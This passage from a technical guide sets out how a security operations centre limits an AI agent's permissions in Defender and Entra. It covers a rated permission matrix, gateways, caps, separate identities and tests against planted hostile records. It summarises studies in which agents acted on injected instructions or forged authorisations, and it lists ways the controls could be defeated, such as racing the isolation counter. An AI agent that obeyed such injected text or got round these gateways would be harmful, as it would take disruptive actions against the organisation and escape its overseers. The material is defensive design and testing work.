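None of the twelve permissions can be granted freely, because none started with tolerable ratings in all three columns. That test is meant for smaller permissions, such as reading the on-call rota.

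In the finished matrix, the harm column gives the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, in that order, before any of the company's limits apply. The cap column also gives the highest level of harm still possible under the cap.

| | Permission | Harm | Reach | Reversibility | Decision | Cap | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read alerts and device inventory | 3/1/1 | All 4,300 machines | A leak can't be undone, but the information soon goes out of date | Grant with cap | No outbound connections; leaves level 1 | None |
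| 2 | Search all logs | 4/4/4 | Records of 5,000 people | A leak can't be undone | Grant with cap | Triage logs only, passwords masked, no outbound connections; leaves level 2 | None |
| 3 | Search and purge mail | 4/4/4 | 5,000 mailboxes | A leak can't be undone; some deletions may be permanent | Withhold | – | Analyst runs the agent's draft |
| 4 | Close or edit alerts | 3/4/1 | Every alert | Alerts can be reopened, but a missed intrusion can't be undone | Grant with cap | Only rules the SOC could switch off; no outbound connections; leaves level 2 | Analyst closes all other alerts |
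| 5 | Isolate and release devices | 1/3/4 | 4,000 workstations and 300 servers | Hours, if analysts can still sign in | Grant with cap | Five ordinary workstations an hour for the whole agent; leaves level 2 | Analyst for releases and requests above the cap; shift lead for servers |
| 6 | Run commands on devices | 4/4/4 | Every device, with no fixed limit | Often irreversible | Withhold | – | Analyst runs commands |
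| 7 | Add detection exclusions | 1/4/1 | Every device | Easy to remove, but an intruder's work under it may be permanent | Withhold | – | Security engineer adds exclusions |
| 8 | Block addresses, domains or files | 1/4/4 | 4,000 workstations | About three hours | Require approval | Adds blocks only; protected list | Analyst on shift |
| 9 | Disable and enable accounts | 4/4/4 | 5,000 accounts | Hours, or more than a day if administrators are locked out | Require approval | No administrators or emergency account | Shift lead |
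| 10 | Revoke sessions and reset passwords | 4/4/4 | 5,000 accounts | Minutes for sessions; mail read with a new password can't be taken back | Grant session revocation with cap; withhold password resets | 20 accounts an hour, no administrators; leaves level 2 | Analyst above the cap; help desk resets passwords |
| 11 | Wipe devices | 1/4/4 | 4,000 workstations | Up to three weeks to rebuild; some files lost for good | Withhold | – | Two administrators, who do it themselves |
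| 12 | Assign roles or add credentials to applications | 4/4/4 | The whole tenant | Uncertain, since it can remove the people who would undo it | Withhold | – | Two administrators, who do it themselves |

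## Enforcing the matrix and testing it

Defender and Entra check only the agent's credential, so the matrix alone doesn't restrict what the agent can do. To enforce each row, the SOC has to change the credential or put a control between the agent and the product.

The withheld rows, permissions 3, 6, 7, 11 and 12, are the easiest to enforce. An administrator removes each permission, then exports the credential's permissions again to check that it is gone.

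Some products can also limit a permission to certain objects. Office 365 for IT Pros mentions RBAC for Applications, a Microsoft feature that can restrict which of a tenant's mailboxes an app with a mail permission can reach. Instead of withholding permission 3 entirely, the company could try limiting the agent to the mailbox where employees forward suspicious messages.

Most of the other rows don't match any permission that Microsoft offers. For example, Machine.Isolate allows an agent to isolate and release any device, while row 5 allows it to isolate only five ordinary workstations an hour and doesn't allow releases. To close that gap, the SOC can put a gateway in front of Defender, give each workflow its own identity, or reduce the permissions it grants.

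### Gateways

A gateway is a program that holds the product's key so that the agent never has it. The agent sends its request to the gateway, which applies the row's limits in ordinary code and then calls the product itself. The company's gateway handles a request under row 5 like this:

1. If the request is a release, hold it for an analyst.
2. If the target belongs to an administrator or a SOC analyst, refuse it. If it is a server, hold the request for the shift lead.
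3. If the agent has already isolated five workstations in the past hour, hold the request for an analyst.
4. Otherwise, call Defender and record the request, the result and the alert behind it.

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues built a gateway that doesn't let the model write commands (*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, 2026). The model picks from six kinds of action, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and supplies the target. The gateway checks that the target has the right form and builds the command from a template.

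In one test, 54 alerts from three simulated attacks went through a live system, and the model proposed 41 actions. Of these, 36 were correct, and all 36 blocked the address behind a password-guessing attack. Once, the model tried to stop a malicious program but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. The other four times, an intruder was using a valid account, and the model blocked an address instead of disabling the account. The system held all 41 actions for approval, so none took effect.

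Checking the form of a request catches only some of these mistakes. Koutidis and colleagues say their software would have rejected the wrong target for the stop command. The four address blocks were well formed and on the list, so only a person could have noticed that the stolen account still worked. A form check would also accept a request to block the company's own sign-in page, so row 8 needs its protected list. The 41 requests from 54 alerts are twice the number the company allows one analyst to approve in a shift.

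Gateways add delays as well as work for staff. Koutidis and colleagues also used a language model to screen their main model's inputs and outputs. With screening, the system caught 94.5% of 200 hostile inputs, up from 25%, but the median time per call rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. At that speed, the calls in a 200-call investigation would take 47 minutes. Addington measured an average delay of 54 milliseconds for Agent-Lock's fixed rules, so the company uses fixed rules for every action and doesn't rely on model screening. Somebody still has to maintain those rules, and if the gateway breaks, the analysts have to do the agent's work by hand.

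A gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, as *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) confirmed by comparing gateways' records with what the operating system observed. The company therefore removes every other key from the agent's machine and blocks its network connections, except those to the gateway and the model. The gateway becomes a tempting target, since an intruder who controlled it could use every key it holds without limits. The company treats it as a critical asset that the agent can't isolate.

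Writing the rules into the agent's instructions would be easier than enforcing them outside the model, but it can increase violations. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two models that drafted response plans for 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. Adding the policy text made Claude Sonnet 4.6 break the rules much more often, an effect as large as a rise from 30% to about 82%. The same text shifted GPT-5.2 slightly the other way. A rule engine outside the models then removed 466 actions that lacked the required approval, and the plans still covered as much of the analysts' recorded work as before. The models only wrote plans, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do with working tools.

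### Separate identities and lower grants

Zeltser recommends a separate identity for each workflow, with only the permissions that workflow needs, and warns against letting the agent choose which identity it uses. The company could give the triage identity permissions 1, 2 and 4, and the containment identity permissions 5, 8, 9 and 10. In 12 of the 21 possible pairs of these permissions, the two would then belong to different identities.

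Separate identities add another set of keys to store, replace and review for each workflow. They also can't split a single permission, so the containment identity could still release devices. The company still rates the two as one agent because they share tickets.

The split still limits what somebody can do with one stolen key. It also makes the logs easier to read, because an isolation attempt from the triage identity is a sign that something is wrong. The company uses both methods, with the gateway holding two keys and choosing between them.

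If neither a gateway nor a separate identity can enforce a row, Zeltser advises lowering the grant to a level the team can enforce. The agent then drafts the action and an analyst carries it out. This needs no new software, but it delays containment. Lower grants also fail when people work around them, for example by restoring a broad permission on a busy night and forgetting to remove it.

| Rows | Control |
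|---|---|
| 3, 6, 7, 11, 12 | Permission removed from the credential |
| 1, 2 | Triage identity; SIEM role limited to triage logs; no outbound connections |
| 4 | Gateway checks which detection rule raised the alert |
| 5 | Gateway checks the target and counts isolations |
| 8 | Gateway accepts only new blocks, checks the protected list and waits for approval |
| 9 | Gateway refuses administrators and the emergency account, and waits for approval |
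| 10 | Gateway passes on session revocations up to the cap and refuses password resets |

### What the Agent-Lock experiment found

Agent-Lock is the published test closest to the company's set-up. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, and Python code allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person.

Agent-Lock's strictest rule blocks every disruptive action against "Tier-0" assets, such as domain controllers, whatever evidence the agent offers. Agent-Lock also treats any machine missing from the asset list as Tier-0. This is a sensible default, but it means that if an intruder plugs an unknown laptop into the network, the agent can't isolate it and a person has to.

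Agent-Lock also limits the number of disruptive actions on each machine and account within a set time. Another rule sends requests to a person when the agent makes more than three medium-risk requests within 60 seconds. That rule alone would not stop a patient attacker, who could make 180 requests an hour by keeping to three a minute.

The remaining protection scores how far to trust each source of evidence. A field that outsiders can write, such as the browser name in a web request, starts with low trust, and Agent-Lock rejects high-impact actions that rest on it. The scores change with experience:

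new trust = (1 − η) × old trust + η × (1 if the evidence proved good, otherwise 0)

Here η sets how fast the score moves. If η is 0.1, a source that starts at 0.5 reaches about 0.83 after ten good results. An attacker who can later write to that source inherits its trust. The Tier-0 rule doesn't use these scores, so this doesn't affect it.

Addington built 50 test cases from Bot-IoT, a public set of network traffic, and wrapped them in invented SIEM records. Twenty were clear threats and 15 were odd but harmless. Ten contained hidden instructions, and five were logs forged to blame the organisation's own machines. He ran each case five times with GPT-4.

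| Measure | Runs | No guardrail | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action on a clear threat | 100 | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong or destructive action on a harmless case | 75 | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong or destructive action on a manipulated case | 75 | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Valid action blocked by mistake | 100 | – | – | 6% |

Four of the percentages don't fit the run counts implied by the design. With 75 runs, 10 violations would be 13.3% and 11 would be 14.7%, so no whole number gives 14%, and none gives 10%, 18% or 22% either. All four would fit groups of 50 or 100 runs, so Addington may have used denominators that he doesn't describe. The rates for clear threats do fit 100 runs, and the zeros fit any number of runs.

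A second result is harder to explain. When Addington switched off the trust scores, 8 of the 10 hidden-instruction cases succeeded. Those 10 are among the 15 manipulated cases, so the violation rate for all 15 should have been at least 53%. Yet the agent with only a format check had a violation rate of only 18%, even though it had fewer protections. The unprotected rates are therefore too uncertain to show how much harm Agent-Lock prevented.

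If the 75 runs were independent, finding no violations would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. But the runs repeat 15 cases, and if repeats of a case behave alike, the limit is nearer 18%. The experiment tested only the checks on single actions, not the quotas. It also used one model from 2023 and invented records, so it can't show how a newer agent would behave or how an attacker would adapt to the rules. Addington lists reconstructed real incidents and a second dataset as next steps.

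Addington also proves that no executed action can disrupt a Tier-0 asset, assuming the asset list labels those assets correctly. If an administrator turns an ordinary server into a domain controller and nobody updates the list, the rule lets the agent isolate it, because the safe default covers only assets missing from the list. The prototype copies the list once an hour and caches labels for up to 60 minutes, so even a prompt correction could take nearly two hours to take effect. The proof also covers revoking users and changing access rules, but his sample rule blocks only isolation and shutdown.

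The company adopts the rule for its six domain controllers, so not even the shift lead can approve the agent's request to isolate one. It takes the controllers' names from the directory instead of a hand-kept list, and it treats a machine as critical if any of its records marks it as critical.

### Hiding tools until authorisation arrives

A gateway checks a request after the agent has made it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes software that acts earlier, hiding a risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted step has recorded an authorisation. For example, an agent asked to summarise an email never sees the tool for deleting it.

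For every tool, a developer records what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and which authorisation it requires. The software then looks for the route to the goal with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 risk, a medium-risk one 1 and a high-risk one 4. The software picks the route with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the total risk. The organisation chooses λ, and a higher value makes the software avoid risk more strongly. Suppose the agent could finish in one high-risk step or three low-risk ones. With λ at 0.25, the scores are 2 and 3, so the software picks the high-risk step. With λ at 2, they are 9 and 3, so it picks the three low-risk steps.

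Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool looked useful before anybody had authorised it. They put three versions of a hostile instruction into each task, for 240 attacks per model. Under an earlier method that showed only the tools needed next but ignored risk, each of the seven commercially hosted models made the dangerous call in 25% of attacks. No model made the call when risky tools were hidden. The rates under the earlier method were identical because it exposed the dangerous tool in exactly 20 of the 80 tasks.

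A badly chosen λ makes the software block too much. In a simulated run, half the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool failed when λ was 0.5, and none failed when it was 2.

When Iyer and Suresh Babu let the hostile text forge the authorisation, the rate of dangerous calls returned to 25%. Their set-up comes close to this weakness because reading an email is one of the steps that can authorise deleting it, though they say the authorisation rests on verified metadata or a user's explicit action, not on the email's text. A SOC would make the equivalent mistake if it treated an alert that names a machine as authority to isolate it.

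The tasks used email, file and calendar tools, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for security tools. The method also doesn't stop the agent from choosing the wrong target once a tool is visible. The company hides its containment tools while the agent triages alerts. It accepts authorisation only from its approval system, where a person has signed in, and it keeps the hourly cap in place.

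### Testing the company's own rows

The SOC tests its rows in a test tenant with spare machines and invented accounts. For each permission the agent will hold, it follows the same steps:

1. Call the permission directly, without the model or the gateway, against an ordinary target, a critical one and many at once.
2. Repeat the calls through the gateway.
3. Undo each action and time it.
4. Plant misleading records, let the agent work, and check whether any action exceeds its row.
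5. Correct the ratings and the decision.

The direct calls test the first rating, which ignores the company's safeguards, and the calls through the gateway test the second. A tester who used only the gateway would not learn what a stolen key could do.

A call can return success even if the action did more than its name suggests. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), a trial on a simulated network, blocking a machine also stopped its monitoring software from sending alerts, so the defending agent could no longer see what happened there. Some other defensive actions turned machines off. After each call, testers should check whether the machine still reports to the EDR and the SIEM, and whether anything that depends on it has failed.

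*AgentSOC* (2026) describes a system that starts each response in dry-run mode, with audit logs and a way to roll back. A dry run shows which actions the agent would choose, but it can't replace the test tenant because side effects appear only when the actions are carried out.

The "many at once" test should try to defeat the counter. Ten simultaneous isolation requests might all pass if the gateway reads the count before it records any of them. Restarting the gateway might reset the count to zero. The company tests both cases and splits the requests between the agent's two identities, because the cap applies to the whole agent.

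Measuring how long an undo takes can change a rating. The company assumed that an analyst could release a device in 2 minutes, so it estimated that isolating 1,000 workstations would lose about 3,400 user-hours. At 3.5 minutes per device, the loss would be about 5,900 user-hours, which is still level 3. At 6 minutes, it would pass 10,000 and reach level 4. Someone from the night shift should do the timed test, because an expert working at midday would make the undo look faster than it will be.

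The tests can also settle several questions that the company has so far answered by assuming the worst.

| Row | Test | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Isolate a spare server running the same version of Windows as the domain controllers | If the call fails, workstations determine the availability rating, which falls from 4 to 3 |
| 5 | Isolate a laptop behind a full VPN, then release it | If the release fails, the recovery time must include reaching the laptop in person |
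| 8 | Add a block, then ask the gateway to allow an address | If the gateway allows it, the company withholds the permission until it fixes the gateway |
| 9 | Disable a test account that has an administrator role | If Entra refuses, confidentiality falls from 4 to 1 and integrity from 4 to 3; availability stays at 4 |

The planted records should include more than commands to the agent. The company uses a file name with a hidden instruction, hostile text spread over several log entries, a forged log that blames one of its own servers, and a ticket comment claiming that the shift lead has approved an isolation. The SOC records what the agent requests separately from what takes effect. A bad request is a reason to examine the model, but the row fails only if an action beyond its limits takes effect.

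A careful model might never make a bad request, which would leave the gateway untested. Iyer and Suresh Babu therefore also tested an artificial agent that always obeyed a hostile instruction when the tool was visible. The company does the same with a short script that requests the worst action each row could allow. The script needs few repetitions because fixed rules should give the same answer each time, but the real model needs many more.

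Replaying old incidents gives a better measure of ordinary mistakes. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) turned 129 anonymised incident patterns into 794 test cases by recreating them in controlled cloud environments. The researchers' agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. At that rate, a SOC with 500 false alarms a day would still have to handle 133. The researchers tested their own agent and used a language model as the judge, so the figures are more useful as an example of what to measure than as a target.

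A gateway that blocked everything would pass all the attack tests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also measuring wrongly refused requests, the burden on users, delays and whether the audit trail survives, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria. The company sets its own limit of refusing no more than 6% of valid requests, the rate in the Agent-Lock experiment. Above that, it expects analysts to start looking for ways around the gateway.

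### How the matrix goes out of date

Vendors can add narrower permissions to replace broad ones, as Microsoft recently did. Office 365 for IT Pros reports that apps can now create accounts with User.Create, or modify them with User.ReadUpdate.All, without the broader User.ReadWrite.All. A third permission, AppRegistration.Create, lets an app only register new applications. Microsoft documented it before it reached the writer's tenant.

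A SOC can find these additions by exporting the permissions that Graph defines in its tenant, which are the ones an administrator can grant today, and comparing them with last month's list. Upcoming permissions appear in the documentation.

The other kind of change adds an operation to a permission without changing its name. Comparing lists of names won't reveal this, so the company also checks the API reference for changes to each permission the agent holds. The gateway refuses any operation it doesn't recognise until somebody has rated it.

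Switching models doesn't change the gateway's limits, but the new model may make different mistakes or send more requests for approval. Barbieri and colleagues found that two models can react to the same policy text in opposite ways, so results from the old model don't carry over. Before switching, the company replays its old incidents and planted records on the new model.

Assets change most often, such as when an employee becomes an administrator, a spare server becomes a domain controller, or an ordinary account starts running a payment system. Every hour, the company compares its lists with Entra and the directory and pages an analyst about differences that involve critical assets.

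### Expiry and five metrics

Zeltser gives every row an expiry date because nobody can be sure of noticing all these changes. When the date passes, any action the agent was taking on its own needs a person's approval until the accountable person renews the row. Actions that already need approval stay as they are. The accountable person must base the renewal on the agent's recent record. Zeltser suggests matching the default period to a review the organisation already holds, such as an annual one, and adjusting it mainly for the possible damage.

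The company's permissions in rows 1, 2 and 4 expire after three months, and those in rows 5, 8, 9 and 10 after six. The first group has a shorter limit because a leak or a hidden attack can go unnoticed for a long time. Under Zeltser's rule for reading, an expired row 2 would send every log search to an analyst, who would soon approve them by habit, so the company stops the searches instead. It also requires a new test of the limits before each renewal.

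Zeltser proposes five metrics for checking whether a matrix works. He leaves most of the thresholds open, so the company chooses its own.

| Metric | What a bad result means | The company's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue renewals | Nobody is reviewing the row, or the agent has kept authority that nobody renewed | Any row more than seven days overdue loses its permission |
| Time from trigger to enforced change | The SOC knows about a problem but the tools still allow it | One working day to reopen the decision and four hours to change the tools; 10 minutes to stop an agent that an attacker may be steering |
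| Renewals without evidence | People are renewing rows by habit | None |
| Drift between the recorded grant and the enforced permission | The matrix no longer describes what the agent can do | No extra permission survives the daily comparison |
| Incidents traced to the agent's granted autonomy | A rating, a limit or a judgement was wrong | One incident reopens the row; a loss of 1,000 user-hours or more also withdraws the permission |

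The 10-minute threshold is still a guess, so the company runs a drill every quarter. If stopping the agent takes more than 10 minutes, the company recalculates its estimate for a mass isolation.

These metrics could all look normal even if a cap had stopped working, because an unused cap produces no incidents. So once a week the company runs a script that asks the gateway to isolate six spare workstations. The first five should lose their connection, and the sixth request should go to an analyst.
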